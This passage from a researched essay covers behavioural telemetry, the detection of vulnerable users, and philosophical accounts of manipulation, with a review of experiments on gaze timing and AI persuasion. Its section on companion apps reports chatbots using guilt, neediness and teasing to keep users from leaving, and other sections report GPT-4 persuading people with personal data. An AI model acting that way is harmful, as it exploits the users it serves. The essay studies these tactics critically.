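| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

These figures come from automated detection, and OpenAI cautioned that small changes in how it measures such rare conversations can change the numbers considerably. If a detector wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, false alarms would make up two-thirds of a reported rate of 0.15%. The detector would also miss people who are in danger but never mention it. The estimates indicate roughly how many conversations look alarming rather than how many users are ill.

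Emotional attachment is a special case because the product itself may help create the vulnerability. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* warns that dependence on a conversational system can grow gradually over a long relationship, and that tests at fixed intervals are poorly suited to such risks. An operator with the full history could detect growing attachment and either suggest a break or use the attachment to keep people talking, as some companion apps do with messages that discourage users from leaving.

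Childhood is a vulnerability that platforms have legal and commercial reasons to detect. OpenAI began introducing age prediction for ChatGPT accounts in January 2026. The system uses a person's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day they are active and their patterns of use over time. It applies extra protections to anyone it classifies as under 18, and misclassified adults can remove these by proving their age, for instance with a selfie. Other signals could serve the same purpose. *Mobile Typing as a Window into Sensorimotor and Cognitive Function* (2025) describes a model that estimates a "behavioral age" from the timing of touches on a phone's screen.

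The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that OpenAI's system had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults, which would leave them without the extra protections. The figure may have improved since, and it covers only one type of error. A system could catch every child by classifying everyone as a child, so judging it also requires knowing what share of adults it wrongly restricts. Moving the threshold to lower one error rate raises the other. Adults wrongly restricted by a stricter threshold then have to hand over a photograph of their face to correct the mistake, which creates a new privacy risk.

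### What a flag is worth

A hypothetical screening model looks for a vulnerability that affects 2% of a platform's users. It correctly flags 80% of the users who have the vulnerability (its sensitivity, or recall) and correctly leaves alone 90% of those who don't (its specificity). For 10,000 users, the results would be as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 160 | 40 | 200 |
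| Not vulnerable | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 1,140 flagged people, or 14%, are vulnerable, though this is seven times the base rate of 2%. The error rates in this example are also low for current technology. A model with these error rates would normally have an AUC of at least 0.85, about as good as the Quebec gambling model and far better than predictions of depression across the United States from location data.

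A doctor who diagnosed everyone on the list would be wrong about six people in seven, but she could still use it to decide whom to examine. If a second check had the same error rates, and its errors were independent of the first's, it would flag 128 of the vulnerable people on the list and 98 of the others, raising the share of correct flags to 57%.

An exploiter may not need the second check. Suppose that a £1 bonus brings in an average of £10 from each vulnerable user and nothing from anyone else. Sending it to all 10,000 users would cost £10,000 and bring in £2,000, a loss of £8,000. Sending it only to the flagged users would cost £1,140 and bring in £1,600, a profit of £460. The model is wrong about most of the people it flags, and it has still turned a losing scheme into a profitable one. In general, targeting pays when

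share of flags that are correct × gain from each vulnerable person > cost of reaching one person

Even a very poor model can pass this test if the message is an email that costs almost nothing to send. But a scheme that cheap might be profitable without any targeting, and the model's value would then be in choosing the best moment or the right offer.

At a base rate of 0.15%, which is OpenAI's estimate for signs of suicidal planning, the same model would be right about only 1.2% of the people it flagged. This is one reason a detector that reads explicit statements is more useful in an emergency than one that measures typing speed.

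The harm to the 980 people wrongly flagged depends on what the company does next. A message with a helpline number would waste a few seconds of their time. Freezing their accounts or demanding bank statements would be a serious intrusion, and a false label of depression or addiction could harm them later if the company shared it with an insurer or lender. If an exploiter used the model, most of them would just receive a bonus, though the extra offers might lead a few to develop the problem that the model had wrongly attributed to them. The 40 vulnerable people whom the model missed would not receive the exploiter's offers, but they would also get no help from a programme meant to provide it.

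## When influence counts as manipulation

A betting site that detects a customer chasing losses can offer a bonus or suggest stopping for the night. Both responses rely on the same inference and may change what the customer does next, but most people would call only the bonus manipulative. Philosophers disagree about what makes one response manipulative and the other not.

Philosophers mostly agree that manipulation differs from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons to consider, and from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts of manipulation into three groups, which describe it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

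### Four accounts and their counterexamples

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to steer people's decisions without their knowledge, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Susser and colleagues accept that this can cost people money, but they think the deeper harm is to autonomy.

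An open guilt trip is a counterexample to the account on which manipulation must be hidden. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows one from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York. Her father keeps telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. He seems to have manipulated her openly. Defenders of the account can reply that if Janice couldn't resist, her father coerced her, and if she could, she merely acted on a bad reason.

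Klenk has another objection, which doesn't depend on anyone's intuitions about Janice. If manipulation has to stay hidden, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride manipulates the buyer only if the buyer doesn't notice, even though the salesman does the same thing either way. Counting attempts to hide the influence would solve this problem, but it would not cover the guilt trip.

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares a manipulator to someone adjusting three psychological levers, belief, desire and emotion, each of which has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. Manipulating someone means trying to move a lever away from its ideal. In one example, Jill is worried about layoffs at work.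 Her partner Jack reminds her of them while they are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, because anxiety will make her easier to bully. He doesn't lie, but he makes her focus on a fact that is irrelevant to the decision. Software that could detect anxiety might help an advertiser exploit it in the same way.

According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, this is the most influential account, but it has trouble with nagging. A teenager who asks his father for a new phone forty times may get it without giving him any false belief or misplaced emotion. Noggle has since developed a broader theory, the subject of his paper *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he now thinks pressure works by making people act against their better judgment, which is also a mistake. But a father who calmly decides that ending the nagging is worth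 the price of a phone doesn't seem to have made a mistake.

Other philosophers treat nagging as a central case, because they regard manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In an early example by Faden, Beauchamp and King, a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient takes it to stay on good terms with him. Iago is a counterexample to the claim that all manipulation is pressure, because he tricks Othello into suspecting his wife without pressuring him. But most of these philosophers claim only that some manipulation is pressure. They still need to explain why some pressure seems fair, such as when an employee honestly says she will leave unless she gets a raise.

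Klenk's own account is about disregard for reasons. On his view, someone acts manipulatively if he

- intends to make another person do, think or feel something by a certain method, and
- does not care whether that method reveals to the person any reasons she has for doing so.

Klenk calls this "careless" influence, though a manipulator may take great care to find the method that works best. A job applicant who wears an expensive suit is a counterexample, since he probably doesn't care whether the suit reveals a reason to hire him. Klenk uses "manipulation" in a morally neutral sense and suspects that parents are often right to manipulate young children, so he could accept that the applicant is manipulative. But then showing that a product manipulates people would not show that it wrongs them.

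### Rosenberg's control loop

These accounts mostly concern single acts of influence. Rosenberg (2023), in *The Manipulation Problem*, warns that conversational AI threatens people's epistemic agency, meaning their control over their own beliefs. In his later work on augmented reality, Rosenberg describes what he calls the AI manipulation problem as a loop with four steps:

1. The system tries to influence a particular person.
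2. It detects the person's reaction.
3. It adjusts its tactics.
4. It repeats the first three steps in pursuit of its objective.

He compares this to a thermostat. A homeowner chooses a temperature, a thermometer measures the room, and the thermostat turns the heater on or off. In the AI version, a sponsor chooses the goal, cameras and eye trackers replace the thermometer, generative AI replaces the thermostat, and a person replaces the house.

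In Rosenberg's main example, a man wearing augmented reality glasses sits in a coffeehouse. While he is looking away, the system adds a simulated couple chatting at the next table, and he takes them for real customers. Once the sensors suggest that he is listening, the couple begin to praise their new car. If he pays more attention when they mention the engine, they talk about performance, and if the sound system bores him, they stop discussing it.

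Comparing a system to a thermostat shows how it could influence people without understanding them. A thermostat has no theory of insulation, but if someone leaves a window open and the room stays cold, it keeps the heater on. In the same way, a sales program can abandon a pitch that isn't working and try another, which a printed advertisement can't do. The comparison also makes clear that the person being influenced, like the house being heated, has no part in setting the goal.

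However, a thermostat works because its thermometer is accurate and heating a room reliably warms it. Sensors detect feelings much less accurately, especially in strangers. Rosenberg suggests that the man's pupils might contract slightly at a provocative remark, but excitement normally widens them, so a controller built on that assumption would read the signal backwards. People are also less predictable than rooms. A customer may enjoy hearing about engines on Monday and be sick of them by Tuesday, or notice the pattern and take off the glasses.

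Influence can also change the evidence a system uses to check its own inferences. *Mental AI* (2026) discusses a chatbot that infers loneliness and responds with increasingly intimate language. If the user later says she is lonely, the chatbot may have been right all along, or it may have made her lonelier or taught her to describe herself that way.

A loop can work with a poor sensor if it gets enough readings. Suppose one of two sales pitches interests a customer more, and each reading of her face identifies that pitch 60% of the time. If the errors are independent, the majority of 11 readings will be right about 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 readings about 98% of the time. This works only if her preference stays the same, which is more plausible over one conversation than over a year. A company can also record what she buys instead of reading her face. Purchases are rarer than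 smiles, but they measure what the company wants much more directly.

Experiments are needed to determine whether such loops make influence stronger. The loop can't serve as a definition of manipulation, because good teachers follow the same four steps when they explain something, watch the class, try a different explanation and repeat.

### Applying the accounts to five cases

Barnhill argues that applied ethicists often do better to identify the feature that prompts the charge of manipulation, and ask whether it is a problem, than to agree on a definition. Four features matter most for behavioural telemetry: whether the person knows why the system acted when it did, whether the influence works by exploiting a weakness, whether it harms her, and whether she would object if she understood it.

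*On manipulation by emotional AI* (Bakir, Laffer and colleagues, 2024) describes focus groups with 46 UK adults, who were concerned that emotion profiling on social media and in children's toys covertly exploits people's weaknesses. In a follow-up survey of 2,068 adults, large majorities were also concerned about manipulation in these two settings. The survey did not measure how often such manipulation happens.

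The table applies the four features to five cases and lists the betting site's two responses separately. It assumes that only the message suggesting a break explains why it appeared.

| Case | Hidden? | Exploits a weakness? | Harmful? | Would the person object? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tutor simplifies a lesson when a pupil seems confused | Yes | No | Rarely | Probably not |
| A shop shows a price when a customer's gaze settles on a product | Yes | No | Rarely | Some would |
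| A companion app offers a subscription when a user seems lonely | Yes | Yes | Depends on whether it helps | Probably |
| A betting site answers loss chasing with a bonus | Yes | Yes | Probably | Perhaps only later |
| The betting site suggests a break instead | No | No | Rarely | Perhaps only at the time |
| A system learns profitable timing with no concept of emotion | Yes | Depends on why the timing works | Depends on what it sells | Depends on why the timing works |

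The tutor example shows that secrecy alone is a poor test of manipulation. The pupil may not know why the lesson became easier, but the change helps her to understand it, so the tutor does not meet Susser and colleagues' full definition. The software could still harm her by mistake, which would be a serious fault in the product but not manipulation. For example, if she frowns when she concentrates, it may keep giving her work that is too easy, and she may fall behind.

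A price is accurate and relevant to the decision, so the shop passes Noggle's test. On Klenk's account, whether the shop was manipulative depends on how it chose its method. It did nothing manipulative if it wanted to inform customers. But if it tested a hundred prompts and would have used whichever sold most, it was careless in his sense, even though the winning prompt happened to be informative. Raising the price for people who looked longer would harm them without necessarily distorting their judgment, so "unfair pricing" would describe it better than "manipulation".

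The accounts may disagree about whether the companion app's offer is manipulation. The offer is covert and takes advantage of a moment of need, so it meets Susser and colleagues' definition. It is less clear whether it meets Noggle's original one. Jill's job had nothing to do with the holidays, but loneliness is relevant to whether someone wants company, so the timing alone may not misdirect the user's attention. If the app's character said that it would miss her, the company would be trying to give her a false belief, and Noggle's theory would clearly apply. Most philosophers think that manipulation can wrong people even when it benefits them, so the offer might still wrong her even if the subscription made her less lonely.

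Noggle's theory gives the most direct reason to call the betting bonus manipulative, because it counts tempting people as manipulation. The bonus strengthens a desire that the customer may already think he should resist. Bakir and other colleagues had earlier proposed that persuasion is non-manipulative only if it is informed and involves no threats or incentives. The bonus fails that standard because it is an incentive, but every supermarket discount would fail it for the same reason.

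Whether the customer would object depends on when someone asks him. At three in the morning he may want the bonus and resent the suggestion to stop, but by lunchtime he may think the opposite. His calmer judgment seems the better guide, particularly if he had already set a spending limit.

The suggestion to take a break passes all four tests if it is worded something like "You have lost £400 tonight", since that gives him a reason to stop. If the site faked a technical fault to make him leave, it would be manipulating him for his own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which a man uses a manipulative tactic to stop a friend from returning to an abusive partner. He may be justified overall, but an honest method would have been better if one was available.

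### Whether manipulation requires intent

In the fifth case, a hypothetical online shop uses software that varies when it sends offers and keeps whatever schedule raises sales. Nobody set out to exploit anyone. For some customers, the software settles on 1 a.m. They may work late shifts and like to shop then, or they may be awake because they are miserable. The software has only clock times and sales records, so it can't distinguish between these reasons.

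The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm of this kind and sets out several views on whether it manipulates people. Manipulation might not require intent, or it might, in which case the software doesn't manipulate anyone. Some philosophers take a middle position and call such influence "manipulation-like". Others think the fault is a lack of care, including on the designer's part, about how the influence works.

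The last answer fits the case best. The shop wanted to change what customers did, and it gave the software no way to tell whether they bought out of convenience or misery. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that this combination, an aim to influence someone and recklessness about the means, can be manipulation. If manipulation strictly required an intent to exploit, companies would also benefit from not investigating why their offers work. If an employee discovered that most customers who bought at one in the morning tried to cancel the next day, the shop could no longer call the schedule an accident if it left the software running.

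Intent still matters for blame, since a company that seeks out miserable customers is worse than one that fails to check. It matters less to the customers, who may lose the same amount either way. Lawmakers have considered dropping the requirement of intent. Bakir and colleagues report that in June 2023 the European Parliament amended the draft AI Act so that its prohibition would cover systems that had the effect of distorting behaviour, whatever the provider intended.

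A rule limited to systems that infer emotions could miss the shop's software. *Mental AI* proposes testing whether a system uses a mental inference by keeping the input the same, changing or withholding the mental interpretation, and seeing whether the response changes. A company could not escape this test by renaming its loneliness score "engagement", because the test depends on what the score stands for in practice. But the test would not cover the shop's software, which has no mental interpretation to change or withhold.

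### What disclosure and consent change

Klenk doubts that telling people about manipulation ends it, as it should if manipulation has to be hidden. His example is Zaire, an expert in online advertising who has no plans to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but she still begins to doubt her decision.

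Disclosure makes the most difference in the case of the shop that shows prices. A sign saying "Look at a product to see its price" would remove most of the objection to what the shop does. The betting site could explain just as honestly that the customer qualified for the bonus by trying to win back his losses. Some customers might then close the page, but the bonus would still exploit the same weakness in the rest and do them the same harm.

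What the company discloses also matters. A "sponsored" label on the companion app's offer would show the user who was paying, but not why the offer came that evening. Telling her that she seemed lonely would be more informative and would let her correct a mistake, but it might also change how she sees herself. *Mental AI* recommends that people be able to refuse, delay, override and contest such inferences, which would let them act on what they were told.

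Many philosophers also think that manipulation makes consent invalid. If an app's request to send personalised offers is timed for when a user feels lonely, her agreement doesn't show that the offers are acceptable. Consent is stronger when the user asks for the influence in advance. If a gambler asks the site on a calm Sunday afternoon to interrupt him whenever he starts chasing losses, the interruption carries out his own plan. A box that he ticked when he opened the account is much weaker evidence of what he wants. Under the Court of Appeal's ruling in the Sky Betting case, ticking it can be valid consent in law whatever his state of mind, but that doesn't show that he would endorse a bonus if he understood why he was getting it.

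Even sincere approval can result from the influence itself. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a forum post about AI alignment, points out that people's goals can be manipulated, which makes it hard to separate good guidance from manipulation. After a year with a companion app, a user might approve of the offers that made her dependent on it. Asking what she would have said at the start doesn't fully solve the problem, because people also change their minds for good reasons. A pupil who hated algebra may now be glad that her tutor persisted. Asking the app's user again after a few weeks without it would be more informative.

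## Whether behavioural data makes influence stronger

The hypothetical online shop's software learned to make its offers at 1 a.m. without needing a category such as "lonely". Software that also recorded how customers move or look could learn in the same way. Most scientific objections to emotion recognition concern its labels, so many of them don't apply to software that doesn't use labels.

### Influence without emotion labels

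The argument that influence needs no correct reading of the mind has four premises:

1. The operator can record signals from people, such as gaze or typing speed, along with a result it cares about, such as a purchase.
2. It can vary what it does, for example by changing a message or the moment when the message appears.
3. The signals predict which action will work best on a given person at a given moment.
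4. The operator can collect enough data to learn the pattern before the pattern changes.

If all of these are true, a learning algorithm can choose actions directly from signals. In one common design, called a contextual bandit, the program estimates how well each action works for each pattern of signals. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, occasionally tries another, and updates its estimates when it gets the result.

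The premise most likely to fail is that the signals predict which action works best. This asks for more than a signal that predicts sales. Suppose half of a shop's visitors look at a jacket for a long time and half only glance at it. The shop can show them either a discount or customer reviews, and these are the shares who buy:

| | Long look | Glance | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | 12% | 8% | 10% |
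| Reviews | 7% | 11% | 9% |

Without gaze data, the shop does best by showing everyone the discount, and 10% buy. With gaze data, it can show the discount to people who look for a long time and the reviews to people who glance, and 11.5% buy. In general, the gain from a signal s is

average over s of [max over a of P(sale | a, s)] − max over a of P(sale | a)

where a is the action. The first term is the sales rate when the shop picks the best action for each signal, and the second is the rate for the best single action. Now suppose the reviews had sold to only 10% of the people who looked for a long time and 6% of those who glanced. A long look would still predict a sale, but the discount would work better on both groups, so the gaze data would add nothing.

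The need for data favours large companies. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 6,700 people in each group to show that a success rate of 11.5% is better than one of 10%. A popular app could reach that many in a day, but no single customer will ever see thousands of jacket offers. Tailoring offers to one person therefore relies on the assumption that people with similar signals respond in similar ways. That assumption failed for office workers' stress, which a model trained on other people could barely predict.

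Predicting what people will buy directly from their faces, without first labelling their emotions, helps only up to a point. A label such as "anger" leaves out detail that might be useful, and a wrong label misleads. But if angry people's faces vary too much for a program to recognise anger, the same variation could make faces a poor guide to what people will buy.

Few experiments compare a system that uses behavioural data with the same system without it. The best-known ones that do concern where people look.

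### Timing a choice by gaze

Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze*, tried to sway people's answers by changing only when they had to answer. Participants heard a statement such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable", then saw two possible answers on a screen, "sometimes justifiable" and "never justifiable". Before each trial, the computer secretly picked one answer at random as the target. It prompted participants to decide as soon as an eye tracker showed that they had looked at the target for at least 750 milliseconds and at the other answer for at least 250. If that hadn't happened within three seconds, it prompted them anyway.

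Because the target was random, people would choose it 50% of the time if the system had no gaze data. In one experiment, 20 people chose the target in 58.2% of trials, and in a repeat, 21 people chose it in 55.4%. Nobody reported noticing that their gaze controlled the timing. The researchers suggested that portable eye trackers could be used to time interventions on shoppers in the same way.

These percentages leave out the trials that timed out. Newell and Le Pelley argued in 2018 that this could make an effect appear where none existed, because people tend to look longer at the answer they already prefer. In a made-up example of 100 trials, people prefer the target in half and the other answer in half. They always choose the answer they already preferred, so the timing doesn't affect their choices.

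| Answer the person already prefers | Gaze triggers the prompt | Trial times out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Other answer | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

People who prefer the other answer often don't look at the target for long enough to trigger the prompt, so more of their trials time out. People choose the target in 45 of the 75 triggered trials (60%) and in 5 of the 25 trials that time out (20%). Across all 100 trials, they choose it half the time. A researcher who dropped the time-outs would report a strong effect even though the method had none.

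Real results look similar. In *Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements*, Falandays and Spivey (2020) repeated the experiment with 56 students. On the moral questions, the students chose the target in 62.67% of triggered trials but in only 20.18% of time-outs, which made up 23.59% of all trials. Across all trials, they chose it 52.3% of the time, 2.3 percentage points above chance. Most of the apparent effect therefore came from excluding time-outs.

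Pärnamets and colleagues had also reported results for all trials, which were lower, at 53.8% and 53.3%, but still statistically significant. Newell and Le Pelley used the same statements with a different population and found no effect on moral judgments. Falandays and Spivey suspected that too many of those participants already had firm opinions, so they chose statements on which a pilot group had split roughly evenly. This is an imperfect fix, because a group can also split evenly when half its members are certain of one answer and half of the other.

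The strength of the evidence for the remaining 2.3 points depends on the analysis. A simple test on each student's average gave p = 0.007. A mixed-effects model, which also allows for differences between statements, gave p = 0.087, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The results differ partly because the simple test looked only for an effect in the expected direction, while the model's p-value covers both directions. If the model were also tested only in the expected direction, its p-value would be about 0.04. On its own, this is weak evidence that gaze timing sways moral choices.

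The theory behind the method is at least coherent. In a drift-diffusion model, a person's preference wanders up and down as evidence accumulates, and looking at an option tilts it towards that option. Falandays and Spivey simulated it millisecond by millisecond:

change in preference for the option in view = d(A − θB) + noise

Here A is the value of the option in view, B is the value of the other, θ is the weight the other keeps while out of view, and d is the speed of accumulation. With both values and θ set to 0.5 and d to 0.001, looking at the target for an extra half-second added 0.125 to the preference for it. Over one second, the random noise had a standard deviation of about 0.32. More often than not, a prompt timed to gaze should therefore arrive when people are leaning towards the target, but noise would still decide many individual trials.

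However, the simulation exaggerated the effect. For evenly matched options, it chose the target 57.75% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the students. When one option was much more attractive, it still chose the target 55.49% of the time, while students chose it 49% of the time on the factual and opinion questions used for comparison.

### The critics find an effect

The best evidence now comes from Le Pelley and Newell, the two psychologists who raised the objection. Their November 2026 paper, *Exploiting the dynamics of gaze to modulate the evaluation of risky prospects*, reports two experiments on gambling choices, with every trial kept in the analysis. Participants chose between a guaranteed number of points and a 50% chance of a larger number. After each choice, the computer made the chosen option a little worse and the other a little better, until the participant was about equally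 willing to take either. It ran this procedure once with the safe option as the target and once with the gamble.

On average, people treated 100 certain points as equal to a 50% chance of 283 points when the timing favoured the safe option, and to a 50% chance of 266 when it favoured the gamble. The same pattern appeared in both experiments, with 61 and 147 people in the analysis. In the smaller experiment, the computer mixed trials that favoured the safe option with trials that favoured the gamble, so a lasting change in people's appetite for risk cannot explain the difference.

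An operator could in principle use this timing to sell a gamble that pays about 6% less. That figure compares pushes in opposite directions, so the saving might be about half as large when compared with a prompt that favoured neither option.

The experiments also suggest that the system needs less information than the original rule implied. People were looking at the target in about 88% of trials when the prompt appeared, but over the whole trial they had spent less time looking at it than at the other option. The most recent look therefore seems to matter more than total looking time, and an app might need to detect only which option someone is looking at now. The options were 33 degrees apart, and Maynard and colleagues' method of estimating gaze without eye-tracking data has average errors of one to four degrees, so it should be accurate enough to tell left from right.

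### How much gaze timing adds

Ghaffari and Fiedler (2018), in *The Power of Attention*, avoided the time-out problem by making the answers appear and disappear in sequences copied from the gaze of earlier participants. They then checked whether new participants made the same choices as the earlier ones. This guided attention changed only 1.19% of choices overall. It had some effect on moral questions, where people chose the earlier participant's answer 53% of the time, but none on questions about whether to help others.

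An interface can achieve nearly as much without any gaze data. Falandays, Spevack and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-Making in the Human-Machine Interface*, secretly slowed the mouse cursor whenever any of 80 students moved it away from a randomly chosen target. A sideways movement of ten pixels in the wrong direction moved the cursor only 4.5 pixels. The students chose the target 51.4% of the time, and none noticed that the cursor was slower in one direction. On the moral questions alone, the figure was 51.1%, compared with 52.3% for gaze timing on the same statements. The eye tracker may have added about one percentage point, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

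The philosopher Patricia Churchland doubts that the original experiment has much relevance to real moral choices, according to BioEd Online. She argues that people often take time to reflect, and that life rarely presents them with written options. The second point is weaker for online shops, which do present written options. The point about reflection is stronger, because a customer can leave a jacket in the basket and come back tomorrow, whereas in the laboratory the options vanished and people had to answer.

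Falandays and colleagues doubt that anyone could use such methods to control a specific decision by a specific person. They worry more about small pushes adding up over many decisions. If a platform could shift ten million evenly balanced choices by 2.3 percentage points, it would change 230,000 of them, though hardly anyone could tell whether their own choice was one of them.

### Adversaries that learn to steer choices

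The gaze experiments used a rule that people had written, whereas Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, let software learn its own rules. They first trained a neural network to imitate people playing a simple game. They then trained a second program, the adversary, against this simulated player, rewarding it when the player behaved as the researchers wanted. Finally, they tested the adversary on real people.

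In one game, players chose repeatedly between two options, and an adversary tried to steer them toward one of these, the target. Before each choice, the adversary decided which of them would pay. It had to make each option pay in 25 of 100 rounds, so it couldn't make the target pay more often than the other. Players still chose the target about 70% of the time. The adversary tended to let the target pay early, then used up the other option's payouts in rounds when the player was unlikely to choose it.

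In another game, people had to press a key for one symbol and hold back for another. The adversary caused about a quarter more mistakes by arranging the order of the symbols. In the last game, which was about trust, players invested money with the adversary, and it decided how much to give back. Depending on its training, it learned either to keep as much as possible or to make the earnings more equal.

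This is the clearest demonstration that software can steer people without emotion labels. The adversary responded to players' choices and was not given labels for which players were confused, greedy or bored. The 70% figure is also far higher than any result from gaze timing.

However, much of that strength comes from the setting. The players had no reason to prefer either option except the payouts, which the adversary controlled. A customer choosing a jacket, by contrast, already has tastes, a budget and a wardrobe. A video game that decides when players win is closer to the experimental setting. Even there, the operator's power would come partly from its control over rewards rather than from the data. A fixed schedule with plenty of early wins for choosing the target option might achieve some of the same effect without watching the player.

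### Companion apps that answer a goodbye

Some useful signals can be detected without machine learning. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) searched users' messages for 60 expressions, such as "goodbye" and "ttyl", to detect when they were leaving. Between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations in three datasets contained one, and the share rose above half among some of the longest conversations. The most engaged users were therefore the most likely to announce that they were leaving.

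The researchers then tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations per app, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion before saying goodbye. In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye used emotional pressure, such as guilt, neediness or a hint that the user would miss something. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness service run by a public benefit corporation, never used such pressure. Across all six apps, the rate was 31%.

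The contrast with Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave, but not why the other apps behaved as they did. A company might have instructed its model to reply that way, the model might have learned to do so in training, or a user who created a clingy character might have asked for such replies.

De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages, after which people could leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, which worded the neutral reply slightly differently, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

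| Companion's reply | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that it is too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

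Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral one. The teasing reply kept them about six times as long, and its effect seems to have come from curiosity rather than enjoyment. Some of the increase comes from the wording, since someone told there is one more thing will naturally ask what it is. Many people also stayed out of politeness. In about three-quarters of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the person said again that they wanted to leave.

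The teasing reply was also the only one of the five after which the intention to quit was no higher than after the neutral farewell, even on the raw averages. A company that measured both retention and complaints would have good reason to choose it. A company that simply tried all five and kept the most profitable would probably end up with it too.

The teasing reply kept paid participants in the conversation 82 seconds longer in a single session. The experiment did not test whether the reply would still work after the tenth time, or whether it made anyone lonelier or more dependent. It also compared different messages sent at the same moment, so it measured the effect of the wording. A test of the signal would compare the same teasing message sent at that moment and at a random point in the conversation.

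This tactic may not require knowing the user better. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the teasing reply worked about equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15. The results could differ in a relationship of many months, especially for appeals to guilt.

### Advertisements matched to personality

The modern debate about tailored persuasion began with research on targeting by personality. In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), Matz, Kosinski and colleagues ran Facebook advertisements that reached more than 3.5 million people. They estimated how extraverted or open to new experiences people were from the pages they had liked. Advertisements that matched the audience's personality got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or generic ones.

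Those are relative gains on very small numbers. The campaign for a beauty retailer reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases, or about one for every 8,000 people. A 50% increase in that rate could be valuable to the retailer, but it would leave nearly everyone's behaviour unchanged.

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) raised a more serious problem in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*. Facebook did not assign the advertisements at random. Its delivery system is designed to show each advertisement to the people most likely to respond, so the people who saw the matched version may have differed from those who saw the mismatched one. Some of the apparent benefit of matching personalities could therefore have come from Facebook's optimisation. That would weaken the case for personality targeting, but it would fit the argument that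 a system rewarded for results does not need personality labels.

### Personal data in conversations with AI

Language models made it easy to write a different message for every person. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, gender, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 with these facts and human opponents were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. The odds that participants would move towards their opponent's position were 81% higher with GPT-4 given these facts than with human debaters (95% interval 26% to 161%).

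The main comparison in this experiment is between GPT-4 with personal data and humans without it, so it does not isolate the effect of the data. People nonetheless often cite the result as proof that personal data makes AI more persuasive. GPT-4 without the data was not reliably better than the humans, which suggests that the data helped. But the difference between GPT-4 with and without the data could still be small, because one result can pass a significance test while a slightly weaker one fails it. The experiment is stronger evidence that GPT-4 can use personal facts well than of how much those facts add to its persuasiveness.

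Studies that compare tailored with untailored AI messages have found smaller gains. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier research as mixed, reporting that matching messages to psychological traits can make them more persuasive, but that political microtargeting has not consistently outperformed generic messages that were already persuasive.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison, tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts up to 27%. Personal information added less than one percentage point to the change in people's opinions. For comparison, if an ordinary conversation moved someone's opinion by eight points out of 100, a 27% improvement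 would add about two points and a 51% improvement about four. An operator trying to change political opinions would probably gain more from improving the model or its instructions than from buying data about voters.

This is partly because personal data is useful only when different people respond best to different messages. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models persuaded people mainly by supplying large amounts of factual-sounding information. If that approach works best on nearly everyone, tailoring it to a person's profile would add little. Tailoring might matter more when people want opposite things, as in the jacket example, or when a message depends on a particular person's fears.

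### Predicting who will change their mind

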